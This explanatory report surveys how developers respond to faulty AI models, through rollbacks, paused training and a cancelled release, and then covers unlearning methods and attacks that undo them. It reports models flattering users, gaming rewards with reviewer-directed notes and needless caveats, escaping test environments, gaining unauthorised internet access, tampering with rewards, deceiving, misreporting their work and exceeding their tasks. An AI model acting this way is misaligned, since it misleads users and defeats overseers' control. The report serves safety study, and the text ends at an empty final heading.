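Developers keep old versions of their models and can switch back to one. The best-documented example is OpenAI's reversal of an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company withdrew a faulty GPT-4o update. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI had noticed the problem, and late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted on Tuesday that the rollback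 had reached all free users and that paid users would follow.

OpenAI traced the fault to a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not report an experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

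OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Its standard tests had looked good, the small group of users who tried the update liked it, and the release process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI later added one and said it would treat behavioural faults as grounds for blocking a release.

A rollback is unusually thorough for such a quick response. The restored GPT-4o had never gone through the April training, so users no longer faced anything that training had put into the weights, but they also lost the improvements it had brought. The earlier version may still have been sycophantic, since OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI promised further changes to training and system prompts.

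A rollback also needs an earlier version without the fault. If a model learned during pretraining how to make a pathogen more dangerous, every later version is likely to retain that knowledge, and undoing post-training updates will not remove it.

Users could see that ChatGPT had become less flattering, but they could not inspect the rewards or check OpenAI's explanation. Still, the company had given more detail than usual. Willison, who had found its first statement "relatively thin", compared the second to a good engineering report on a service outage.

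Developers can also roll back a model during training. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 31 August 2026) reports that in February Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic resumed training from a copy saved before the model had learned these habits. It also changed the training tasks, because the original ones could have taught the model the same habits again.

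### Retraining and repairing the training process

No developer in these cases announced a retrained model as its immediate fix. If the training process caused the fault, the developer has to repair that process before retraining a model. Much of Anthropic's August post is about such repairs, which the company made before and after a series of incidents that summer.

On 30 July Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests without their usual safeguards, and a mistake in an outside organisation's test environment had left them with internet access. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests, in which the institute had deliberately allowed internet access.

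Anthropic responded by pausing cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. It built a classifier to detect when a model tries to escape its test environment or has unexpectedly reached the internet. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked outside testers to state the limits of each task as instructions. An instruction such as "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone leaves a connection open by mistake. The statement "You do not have internet access" would then be false, which may make the model less likely to treat what it encounters as real.

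The company also paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks. Before restarting them, it built a modified classifier designed so that training would not reward the model for evading the monitor. By the end of August most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk tasks were still awaiting human review. When OpenAI announced its own pause on 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which had insisted days earlier that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down.

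Anthropic's preliminary explanation is that the models may have explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, because they had been told the test was simulated, and that they were willing to take harmful actions to finish a narrow task. Anthropic suspects that training tasks a model could pass by cheating were partly responsible.

To test this, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real tasks of that kind. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training and several publicly available Claude models misbehaved less. This is good evidence that flawed tasks can cause such behaviour, but weaker evidence that they caused the July incidents. Anthropic does not claim that the tasks were the only cause.

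Anthropic had known about flawed tasks for months. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month, flagged over 10% of those in use and reinstated them only after repairs. Some flawed tasks still got through, sometimes because human reviewers had dismissed an automatic warning. Such repairs can improve the next model, but Anthropic announced no retraining of its released models, which presumably keep whatever they learned from the flawed tasks. It said it was planning an independent review with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

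### Withdrawing or cancelling a model

Fable 5's users lost access on the day of the government's order and regained access to the same model 19 days later. Withdrawing the model gave Anthropic time to build another fix but did not change the weights. A lab cannot withdraw an open-weight model from people who have already downloaded it.

If a developer finds the fault early enough, it can cancel the release. OpenAI said on 28 September 2026 that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking with the user.

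Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and restraint. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at finishing complex tasks and less likely to give up early. OpenAI finds it hard to train an agent that pushes through ordinary obstacles but stops at the limits a user has set. For example, an agent that gets an access-denied error has to work out whether the error is an ordinary obstacle or one of those limits.

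OpenAI did not yet know what had caused the decline. It planned to investigate while it continued to refine the underlying model, and later versions of GPT-6 could include the results of that work. Cancelling the release kept the fault from reaching the public, but a later version could have the same fault if the work does not fix it.

Outsiders have little to judge the fault by. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that Jain said the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, and that the original news report did not identify them. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* summarises the AI Security Institute's results for the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which suggest that it set a low standard. Without OpenAI's usual safeguards, GPT-6 Astra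 completed an unauthorised attack on simulated software projects in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The cases compared

| Case | Response | Cause the developer named | Change to the weights | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy, April–May 2025 | Prompt edit, then rollback | Combined training changes, including rewards from user ratings | Older weights restored | Users could see the behaviour but not the training |
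| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Replies paused, instructions changed | Outdated instructions | None announced | Anyone could read the new prompts |
| Grok's sexualised images, January 2026 | Image tools limited, some edits blocked | None | None announced | Early reports that the block failed |
| Claude Fable 5, June–July 2026 | Suspension, then a new classifier | A narrow gap in the safeguards | None | US government researchers tested the safeguards |
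| Claude test incidents, July–August 2026 | Tests and some training paused, monitoring added | Reckless behaviour, partly from flawed training tasks (suspected) | None announced for released models | METR review planned |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Release cancelled | Under investigation | Refinement of the underlying model continues | Internal tests only |

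## Why are these corrections called patches, and is the description fair?

In most of these cases the developer changed something around the model and left its weights alone. Critics argue that even corrective training, which does change the weights, often stops the harmful output without removing whatever in the model produced it. The evidence mostly supports them on hazardous knowledge but is weaker for tendencies such as sycophancy. How much it matters that the source remains depends largely on who controls the weights.

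### Who uses the word, and for what

In software, a patch is a small change that fixes a fault without replacing the whole program, and the word isn't necessarily a criticism. Nathalie Baracaldo, a research scientist at IBM, uses it approvingly in IBM's *Teaching large language models to “forget” unwanted content*. She likes unlearning because developers can keep their other defences, such as filtering data, and also patch the model whenever something goes wrong "to remove everything that's unwanted". Her team's result fell short of that goal. Unlearning cut a Llama model's toxicity score from 15.4% to 4.8%, though it took only 224 seconds, while retraining would take months.

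Some AI safety researchers have used the word "patch" as a criticism since at least 2023. They object that this training supervises only a model's outward behaviour, and that harmful abilities from pretraining stay in the model, where a jailbreak or further training can bring them out. They would prefer a model to have no dangerous abilities beyond those its work requires.

Two papers from 2026 make related complaints in different terms. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) describe refusals and classifiers as "behavioral layers on top of knowledge the model still has". They object that attackers can get around these layers and that developers must retune them for every release. Most of the team work at AE Studio, a technology company, but two are at Anthropic, which relies on these defences. The researchers are proposing an alternative,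 so they have some interest in stressing the weaknesses of current practice.

Siddiqui and colleagues separate alignment, which makes a model follow human intentions and values, from capability control, which sets limits that hold in every context. Alignment must depend on context, because an answer that suits a classroom may be unethical or illegal elsewhere. Attackers exploit this by presenting a harmful request as an educational one. Under capability control, detailed guidance on making a human pathogen deadlier would be unavailable whatever reason the user gave. A refusal does not meet that standard if a user can ever talk the model out of it.

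### The argument step by step

Corrective training scores what a model produces, not what it stores. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) explains that when developers use DPO for safety, the preferred answer can be a refusal and the rejected answer the harmful content.

Many different internal changes can produce the same outputs. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) describes three possibilities for a model that has stopped using an unwanted ability. The model may have learned a small transformation of the ability, such as reversing its result, it may have lost the ability altogether, or it may be using a different ability more.

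Post-training usually changes the model only slightly. It starts from the existing weights, and Jain and colleagues note that its learning rate, which controls how far each step moves them, is often ten to a thousand times lower than in pretraining. DPO also keeps the model close to a frozen copy. Adding a habit of refusal probably takes less change than erasing every trace of a fact, so the fact tends to remain in the model.

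It is hard to dispute that training scores outputs, or that different models can give the same outputs. The claim about small changes is less certain. If a fault depends on only a few weights, erasing it might be the smallest change available. A habit learned in the last days of training could also be easier to undo than a fact that appeared in thousands of pretraining documents. Researchers have to look inside models before and after a correction to find out whether the claim is true.

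### Wrappers and bypasses

Jain and colleagues did this with models small enough to understand in detail. In one experiment, they first trained a model to count how often the letters a, b and c occurred in a string. They then trained it to count only b, using strings in which b always occurred once more than a. A model that had rarely practised counting b seems to have counted a and added one instead, because it failed on strings without that pattern.

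The model still had the ability to count a's. When Jain and colleagues removed just 5 to 15 neurons, the individual units of the network, the model began counting a's again. They could also recover the count with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal signals. They called the small addition a "wrapper" around the original ability.

Jain and colleagues found a similar pattern in small language models that wrote children's stories. These models had learned to include plot twists, and the researchers fine-tuned them to stop. After one version of this training, 12% of the stories contained a twist, the same as for a comparison model that had never been trained on stories with twists. They then trained both models to write twists. After 30 steps, 56% of the corrected model's stories contained one, compared with 31% of the comparison model's. Nearly all the reported percentages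 are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each was calculated from very few stories. The training loss is better evidence. Within 30 to 300 steps, the corrected models reached a lower loss than the comparison models ever did.

The result depended partly on the learning rate. At the lower of two rates, no version of the training removed a meaningful amount of information about twists. At the higher rate, the trend was similar but weaker. In the counting experiments too, the higher rate sometimes changed the underlying computation. Fine-tuning can therefore do more than add a wrapper, but this is less likely at the low learning rates developers commonly use.

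In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined DPO, a method that labs use in practice. They used it to make GPT2-medium, an early language model, less toxic. They first trained a probe on 561,808 online comments to tell toxic text from other text, then used it to help find 128 vectors in the network that promoted toxic language. Each vector is a fixed set of weights that makes certain words more likely when something in the text activates it. One promoted mostly swear words, and another promoted words such as "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

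The researchers then built 24,576 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations of Wikipedia sentences and trained the model to prefer the harmless ones. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the model's toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The toxic vectors barely changed. Every part of the model scored above 0.99 when compared with its original version, on a scale where 1 means that two sets of numbers point in exactly the same direction. Tiny changes across many layers together shifted the model's internal signals so that they activated the toxic vectors less.

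To check this explanation, Lee and colleagues made seven of the toxic vectors easier to activate by multiplying the weights that trigger them by ten. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its original level, and the model's fluency was unaffected. This is strong evidence that the source of the toxicity still worked after the correction, at least for crude language in a small model.

Jain and colleagues found that the correction made small, local changes, often in the later part of the network, while Lee and colleagues found small changes throughout it. Lee and colleagues suspect the results differ because DPO penalizes moving away from the original model, which ordinary fine-tuning usually doesn't do.

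### What larger models confirm and correct

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej et al., 2024) repeated the toxicity experiment on GPT-2 Medium and the larger Gemma-2-2B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. DPO at least halved the toxicity score in each model, and again the weights barely changed.

Yang and colleagues found less support for the explanation that DPO works mainly by quieting toxic neurons. In each original model, they set only the toxic neurons to their post-DPO activity levels, which should have produced most of the improvement if the explanation were right. In Llama, DPO had lowered the score from 0.496 to 0.241, but adjusting the 256 most toxic neurons lowered it only to 0.488, about 3% of the full effect. The share ranged from 2.5% to 24% across the four models and was highest in GPT-2, the model Lee and colleagues had studied.

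The rest of the improvement came from small shifts across the whole network. Some neurons promoted toxic language less, and others steered the model away from it more strongly. A little under half shifted toward toxicity, but the others outweighed them. So it is too simple to say that the model just avoids a few toxic spots, but these results are not evidence that DPO removed the toxic neurons.

Yang and colleagues also devised a way to adjust neurons' activity while a model runs, without changing any weights. It reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO in all four models, though it somewhat worsened one measure of text quality. Since toxicity can fall this much with the weights unchanged, a fall in toxicity is very weak evidence that anything has been removed from them. DPO changes the weights only slightly, but that does not by itself prove that the toxic behaviour survives in them, because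 those small changes were enough to halve the toxicity. The better evidence is that Lee and colleagues could switch the behaviour back on.

Facts might behave differently from a tendency like toxicity. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared models before and after post-training, mainly in the Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B families. They gave a model a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and a false one, "The city of Seattle is in France", and had it label each as true or false. They then ran the false statement again, but at a single point in the network they copied in the internal signal from the true one. If the model's answer moved towards "true", that point carried relevant knowledge. They repeated this at every point to map where the model kept the knowledge.

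The maps from before and after post-training were almost identical, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher for the Llama models on all seven sets of statements. Signals copied from the original model into the post-trained one nearly always worked. Copying signals from the post-trained model into the original often failed, so post-training had also created new ways of representing the same knowledge.

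Researchers can often find a "direction" for a property, a pattern in the model's internal signals that rises and falls with it. In the experiment, post-training barely changed the direction for whether a statement is true, but it considerably changed the one for refusing a request. This fits the critics' picture of a new refusal mechanism added to old knowledge. But the facts tested were about things like cities and Spanish vocabulary, and nobody was trying to remove them. The experiment shows that ordinary post-training leaves facts where they were, but not whether training aimed at a particular fact would do the same.

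Other studies help explain why the added refusals can be fragile. According to a review of recent work in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), safety training acts mostly on the first few words of an answer and on a small share of the weights. Models also tend to revert towards what they learned in pretraining, which involved far more data. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the emphasis on early words to how models learn to produce text, one piece after another. Once an answer begins "I can't help with that", the rest is easy to predict, so training has little left to correct. An attacker who gets the model past those opening words may meet much less resistance.

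*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) tested whether refusals depend on reasoning by switching off neurons that matter for reasoning, and concluded that current safety training is largely independent of it. A model that refuses because a request looks dangerous, without working out what the request is for, will be easier to fool with a disguised request. The paper proposes training models to reason before refusing. If that works, some of the weakness comes from current methods rather than from post-training itself.

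Except for the story-writing and counting models, these studies mostly used open-weight models with fewer than ten billion weights. The models that labs sell are much larger and go through more elaborate training, and outsiders cannot inspect their weights, so the evidence about those models is indirect.

### When a patch may be enough

A company that serves a model only through its own interface may not need to remove the source of a fault, because users cannot edit the weights or switch off the filters. To obtain harmful content, an attacker has to get a request past the input classifier, avoid a refusal from the model and get the answer past the output classifier. If each layer independently stopped 90% of attempts, only one attempt in 1,000 would succeed. Real layers are less independent, because a disguise that gets past one may also get past the next. Attackers can also keep trying.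 Siddiqui and colleagues still consider it worthwhile to make attacks harder, since most attackers have limited resources.

Some outside controls are stronger than anything training can offer. A program that withholds a banking tool from an agent works regardless of what the agent's weights contain. Siddiqui and colleagues also point out that a model may be able to infer removed knowledge from the harmless facts it has kept, and they think outside controls are the best defence against this. Developers would therefore need those controls even if removal worked perfectly.

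*Machine Unlearning in 2024* raises the question of whether it might be enough for a model to pretend to unlearn, as people often do. That depends on what the person asking for the correction wants. Someone who wants a chatbot to stop giving out their phone number may be satisfied if it reliably stops, but that may not satisfy someone who claims a legal right to have the data deleted.

The comparison with software also partly favours the labs, because software companies routinely release patches and nobody expects one patch to fix every flaw. But a software patch often replaces the faulty code. Training a model to refuse leaves the hazardous knowledge in place, so a programmer would more likely call it a workaround.

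"Patch" can also suggest that a correction covers only the reported examples, which is often unfair. The automated researchers that Chen and colleagues tested found corrections that also worked on benchmarks they had never seen. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) found that DPO could restore safe behaviour across diverse prompts in models that had lost it. It attributes this to DPO rewarding the safer of two answers without making the model imitate particular words. However, a correction that generalises widely can still leave the source of the problem in place.

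When a correction targets a tendency, it is less clear what source would survive it. A developer correcting sycophancy wants to remove the model's tendency to flatter, but the model should keep the concept of flattery, if only to be able to recognise flattery in other people's writing. If the tendency does not return in new situations, under pressure or after further training, calling the correction a patch adds little. Chen and colleagues have not yet tested their corrections that far.

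The word "patch" also doesn't suit every response to a fault. OpenAI undid the faulty training itself by returning to an older version of GPT-4o, and Anthropic repaired its training tasks to address a suspected source of its model's fault.

### When the developer loses control of the weights

The case for relying on layers of safeguards fails most clearly for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove the outside safeguards and train away the model's refusals. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 100 training examples sometimes undid a model's alignment.

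People can weaken a model's safety training without meaning to. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* cites several studies in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instructions had this effect. A business that adapts an open-weight model to answer questions about its products could therefore weaken the model's refusals without noticing. Jain and colleagues pointed out this danger in 2023. IBM adds that any vulnerability in an open model carries over to the many models and applications that people build from it. For these reasons, Siddiqui and colleagues think the most robust defence for open-weight models is to control what goes into the training data.

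Hosted models are exposed to some of the same problems. Anyone who stole a model's weights would also have the knowledge its classifiers had kept from users. Fine-tuning by customers, where a company allows it, could weaken the model's refusals. Safeguards can also fail accidentally, as when Grok's outdated instructions came back, or be left out deliberately, as in the Claude test incidents.

Developers also have to train refusals and retune classifiers again for each new model, because a model pretrained on similar data will probably learn the same hazardous facts. Roland and colleagues would avoid this by confining dangerous knowledge to parts of the network that a developer can delete, but their method has to begin in pretraining, so it cannot help with existing models.

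## How do unlearning methods try to remove knowledge from a finished model?

A developer with a finished model needs a method that works on the weights it already has. Unlearning methods train those weights further, using a forget set about the unwanted content and a retain set of text the model should still handle well. Xu and colleagues write the objective that most of these methods share as

J = λ_f × L_forget + λ_r × L_retain + γ × Ω,

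and training tries to make J small. L_forget measures how much of the unwanted content the model still shows, and L_retain measures how badly it does on everything else. Ω is an optional penalty for moving far from the original weights. The developer sets the three multipliers. The methods differ mainly in how they define L_forget.

### How the two terms compete

Suppose a model's ability to recall veltrane's 41 °C equals s + p, where s is the strength of a shared feature the model uses for chemistry in general and p is the strength of a feature that concerns only veltrane. Both start at 1, and the model's ability to do harmless chemistry depends only on s. Let the forget loss be (s + p)², which is zero when recall is gone, and the retain loss be (s − 1)², which is zero when s has not changed. Each training step moves s and p downhill by 0.1 times the slope of the total loss.

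At the start nothing harmless has changed, so the retain loss has no effect. The forget loss pulls s and p down equally, and the first step lowers both from 1 to 0.6. Recall falls from 2 to 1.2, but the model also loses 40% of s, which it needs for harmless chemistry. In the second step the forget loss pulls s down with a force of 2.4, while the retain loss pulls it up with only 0.8. So s drops to 0.44, and p drops to 0.36.

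Doubling the weight on the retain loss would have left s at 0.52 after the second step, but this protection would also have reduced forgetting, with recall at 0.88 instead of 0.80.

With enough further training both losses reach zero, at s = 1 and p = −1, which counts as perfect unlearning by the scores. But the veltrane feature has become a suppressor that cancels the shared feature, and any later training that disturbs it will bring some recall back. A real network is also much harder to work with, because its features overlap across billions of weights and nobody has labelled which features are shared.

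### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training lowers the model's loss on its training text, so the obvious way to unlearn a text is to raise that loss again. Gradient ascent does this. For each prompt x and answer y in the forget set, it minimises the logarithm of the answer's probability:

L_forget = ln π(y | x).

This loss has no lower bound. Cutting the probability of "41 °C" from 1% to 0.1% lowers the loss by 2.3, and so does cutting it from one in a million to one in ten million, a change no user would notice. Training therefore keeps changing the model long after the answer has disappeared, which damages its other abilities. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call this catastrophic collapse in *Negative Preference Optimization*. In their experiments, forgetting improved briefly and then got worse, while general performance plunged and the model began to write gibberish. Stopping early helps,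 but the right time to stop varied between tasks, and they found no pattern.

In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) give an example of collapse when unlearning hazardous knowledge. Gradient ascent cut the WMDP biology score of Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model, from 63.7% to 27.3%, close to chance. It also cut the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, from 58.1% to 27.0%. When asked which pigment makes plants green, the model produced a string of punctuation. Gradient difference, which adds an ordinary training loss on the retain set, kept the MMLU score at 50.8%, but the model's score on a test of truthfulness still fell to zero.

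In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of work up to mid-2026, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) conclude that gradient ascent takes the model along a new path and leaves the underlying representations largely intact. Describing it as running training backwards is therefore misleading. They also found no method in the families they reviewed that makes a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set.

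### Negative preference optimisation

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) gives the forget loss a floor. Zhang and colleagues took the DPO loss and dropped the preferred answer. With r as the answer's current probability divided by its probability in the frozen original model, the loss is

L_forget = (2/β) × ln(1 + r^β).

As the answer becomes very unlikely, r approaches zero and so does the loss, which can go no lower. For each example NPO pushes the weights in the same direction as gradient ascent, but it multiplies the push by

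W = 2r^β / (1 + r^β).

W is 1 at the start, when r is 1. With β set to 1, W falls to about 0.095 once "41 °C" is a twentieth as likely as it was, so training on that example now changes the model very little. With β at 0.1, W would still be 0.85 at that point. As β approaches zero, NPO approaches gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues proved, in a simplified model, that the distance from the original weights grows in proportion to the number of training steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

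Zhang and colleagues tested negative preference optimization (NPO) on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. Because the authors are fictitious, researchers can fine-tune one copy of a model on all of them and another copy on only those that should not be forgotten. The second copy serves as the retrained model that is normally too expensive to produce, and a statistical test compares it with the unlearned model. Zhang and colleagues counted forgetting as meaningful if the test gave a p-value above 0.05, which means it found no significant difference between the two.

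When the model had to forget 5% of the authors, only the NPO methods passed. At 10%, only NPO with a retain loss passed while keeping most of the model's general performance. With the NPO and retain losses rebalanced, this method passed even at 90%.

These results are good, but the problem was easy because the model had learned about the authors just before, in five passes of fine-tuning. A fact about a pathogen may be spread across thousands of pretraining documents. Also, a p-value above 0.05 means that the test did not detect a difference between the two models, which is weaker than showing that they are alike.

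The two terms did not always conflict in the experiments. Raising the weight on the retain loss from 0 to 2 improved both forgetting and general performance, and forgetting suffered only at higher weights. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the retain data preserved the model's ordinary sentence patterns, so that it gave fluent wrong answers about the forgotten authors, much as a retrained model would. Models trained to say "I don't know" tended to give that reply to common-sense questions too.

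### Representation misdirection

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's activations, the internal signals partway through the network, instead of its answers. Write h(x) for the activations that text x produces at a chosen layer, and h₀(x) for the same activations in the frozen original. The loss is

L = ‖h(x_f) − c × u‖² + α × ‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²,

where x_f is forget text, x_r is retain text, u is a random direction and c sets how far to push. The forget term drives the activations on hazardous text towards the random direction, so the later layers receive a signal they cannot use. The retain term holds the activations on other text where they were.

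RMU grew out of the WMDP project. An early version, which Li and colleagues called CUT, used a direction taken from the model's own activations instead of a random one. They ran the original model on two prompts, one calling it a novice at a subject such as bioterrorism and the other calling it an expert, and took the difference between the activations. Training then pushed the model's activations on hazardous text in the direction from expert to novice. CUT changed only three layers, so it needed little enough compute to use on a model with 34 billion weights.

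CUT lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3% and its MMLU score by 1.5 points. The larger Yi-34B fell from 76.3% to 30.9% on biology and lost 3.9 points on MMLU. Zephyr did about as well as before on MMLU's college biology and computer science sections, but much worse on virology and computer security. Li and colleagues concede that CUT unlearned too much in those two areas. They did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

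Li and colleagues assembled retain sets of harmless virology but got better results with Wikipedia articles on unrelated subjects, since retain text too close to the forget text can teach the model the same knowledge again. Because safe and dangerous biology are entangled in this way, chance largely determines which biology the model keeps and which it loses.

### Damage to harmless questions nearby

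MMLU presents each question by itself, but real prompts often mix harmless questions with text about dangerous subjects. Ling and colleagues define forget-adjacent utility as performance on a harmless question when the prompt also contains something close to the forgotten topic. In their hardest test, they put a WMDP question before an MMLU question and scored only the MMLU answer.

| Model | WMDP biology | MMLU | MMLU after a WMDP question |
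|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 63.7% | 58.1% | 55.9% |
| Zephyr-7B with RMU | 28.6% | 56.5% | 29.5% |
| Zephyr-7B with RMU-LAT | 30.6% | 57.5% | 24.5% |
| Zephyr-7B with RA² | 29.8% | 56.6% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 76.2% | 72.9% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-8B with RMU | 36.3% | 57.3% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B with RMU-LAT | 31.9% | 58.6% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-8B with RA² | 31.0% | 66.6% | 50.6% |

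RMU seems to have done almost no harm to Zephyr's performance on ordinary MMLU questions. But when a hazardous question comes before them, the same model does little better than guessing. RMU-LAT, which adds adversarial training to make the unlearning more durable, does even worse. In one example, Zephyr with RMU correctly named chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green, but answered "This is a saaaa" when the same question followed an introduction about a biosecurity review. A vaccine researcher could run into this failure repeatedly.

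A model that had never learned the hazardous material should not have this trouble with chlorophyll, so the failure also shows that RMU does not produce the same result as retraining. Ling and colleagues attribute the failure to RMU's random direction. RMU pushes activations away from the hazardous region without regard to where they land, and when a prompt touches the forgotten topic, the later layers cannot process those activations properly.

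The paper's own method, RA², collects 5,000 reference points from the model's activations on retain text, then pulls each activation on forget text towards the few nearest points. A second loss term keeps activations on retain text close to those of the original model.

The best evidence for the explanation is an experiment that reversed the pull and left the rest of the method unchanged. Forgetting and the MMLU score hardly changed, but the score after a hazardous question fell from 43.0% to 24.0%. Another experiment cut the weight on the retain term from 260 to 80. The MMLU score fell by only 1.3 points, while the score after a hazardous question fell to 29.3%. Damage near the forgotten topic can therefore become severe before the score on a general benchmark drops much.

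With RA², Zephyr still lost about a quarter of its accuracy after a hazardous question, and Qwen lost almost a third. Ling and colleagues also chose the tests on which their method does well, though they adapted the main ones from other researchers' work.

### Filtering shared features out of the update

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, argue that damage to shared features also explains why unlearning is so easy to undo. In the veltrane example, the first training step left s and p at 0.6 and recall at 1.2. Training the model on harmless chemistry would then restore s to 1 and raise recall to 1.6, even though the new data never mentions veltrane. If the developer had instead left s at 1 and lowered p to 0.2, recall would also be 1.2, but training on harmless chemistry would not raise it because s would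 already be intact.

Sondej and Yang measured how imprecise ordinary unlearning is. In a small Llama model, an update to make it forget that Paris is the capital of France also disrupted the fact that Madrid is the capital of Spain, 84% as strongly. Ordinary unlearning uses every available way to make "Paris" less likely, including weakening the model's representation of the word "capital". The update also affected the Paris fact only about half as strongly in German and Spanish, and much less in Russian and Portuguese, so a developer would have to remove a dangerous fact in several languages.

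CIR removes the shared part of each update before applying it. It changes only the network's MLP modules, where earlier research locates most of a model's factual knowledge. For each piece of text, training computes the change to a module's weights by multiplying two lists of numbers: the activation coming into the module, and a gradient that indicates how the module's output should change. CIR cleans both lists first. For an activation a, it calculates

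a′ = a − (a · m) m,

a_clean = a′ − Σ (a′ · c_i) c_i,

where m is the average activation across the texts, scaled to length 1, and the c_i are the principal components, the directions in which activations vary most from text to text. With a = (5, 1) and m = (1, 0), the first line leaves (0, 1), which keeps only the part that sets this text apart. Sondej and Yang remove the average and 24 components from the activations, do the same with 36 components for the gradients, and recalculate the components after every pass through the forget set.

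The method assumes that whatever is common across texts is irrelevant to the fact being removed. For example, nearly every sentence about capitals activates the feature for "capital", but few activate the link between France and Paris. Filtering individual weights left disruption to other facts at 33% of the useful effect, and filtering whole rows and columns of weights cut this to 5%. Subtracting directions worked better still, because a single number in an activation can contribute to several features.

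CIR's forget loss is the dot product of each module's current output with its original output, and training stops reducing it once it reaches zero. An earlier method, Circuit Breakers, uses the cosine of the angle between the two outputs, which training can lower without removing anything. If the original output is (1, 0) and training turns it into (1, 10), the cosine falls from 1 to about 0.1, although the original signal remains in full. The dot product stays at 1, so training with CIR would continue.

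The main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B and short-answer questions from WMDP, 112 on biology and 165 on cybersecurity. GPT-4.1 wrote simple sentences stating the fact behind each question, and three per fact went into the forget set. Unlearning stopped once the model's loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. A relearning test then retrained the model on 80% of the facts for 100 passes and measured its accuracy on the other 20%.

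After this attack, CIR's reduction in accuracy was 80 times that of the best other method on biology and 30 times on cybersecurity. Sondej and Yang had allowed the other methods, gradient difference and Circuit Breakers, 30 times as much damage, because with damage limited to 0.1% neither lowered accuracy by more than a point. The ratios are so large partly because almost none of the other methods' reduction remained after the attack. If half a point remained, for example, a reduction of 40 points would be 80 times as large. The retain term also mattered a good deal, since without it accuracy after the attack was 51% on biology and 41% on cybersecurity, well above chance.

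Allowing CIR to do ten times more damage added little unlearning that survived the attack. In 50 runs, an attack could undo the unlearning that happened after damage passed 0.1%, but not the unlearning before that point. This supports the theory that attackers repair the damage. The 0.1% threshold is less certain, because Sondej and Yang found it by trial and error on the same runs.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) later tested CIR in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*. They applied it to Qwen2.5-3B and then retrained the model on a fifth of the forget set. Biology accuracy rose only from 31.4% to 32.3%, compared with a rise from 36.7% to 42.3% when gradient ascent was used instead. They had no incentive to favor CIR, because they were proposing their own method. Their method blocks changes to any weight that was not already promoting the harmful answer, so that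 training cannot turn such weights into suppressors. After retraining, it did better than CIR by less than a point on each subject.

CIR is the most convincing of these methods on isolated facts, but Sondej and Yang doubt that its current form would work on tendencies such as deception or power-seeking. The features behind a tendency may appear in a large share of ordinary text, in which case CIR would filter them out of the update as irrelevant.

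### Training against relearning

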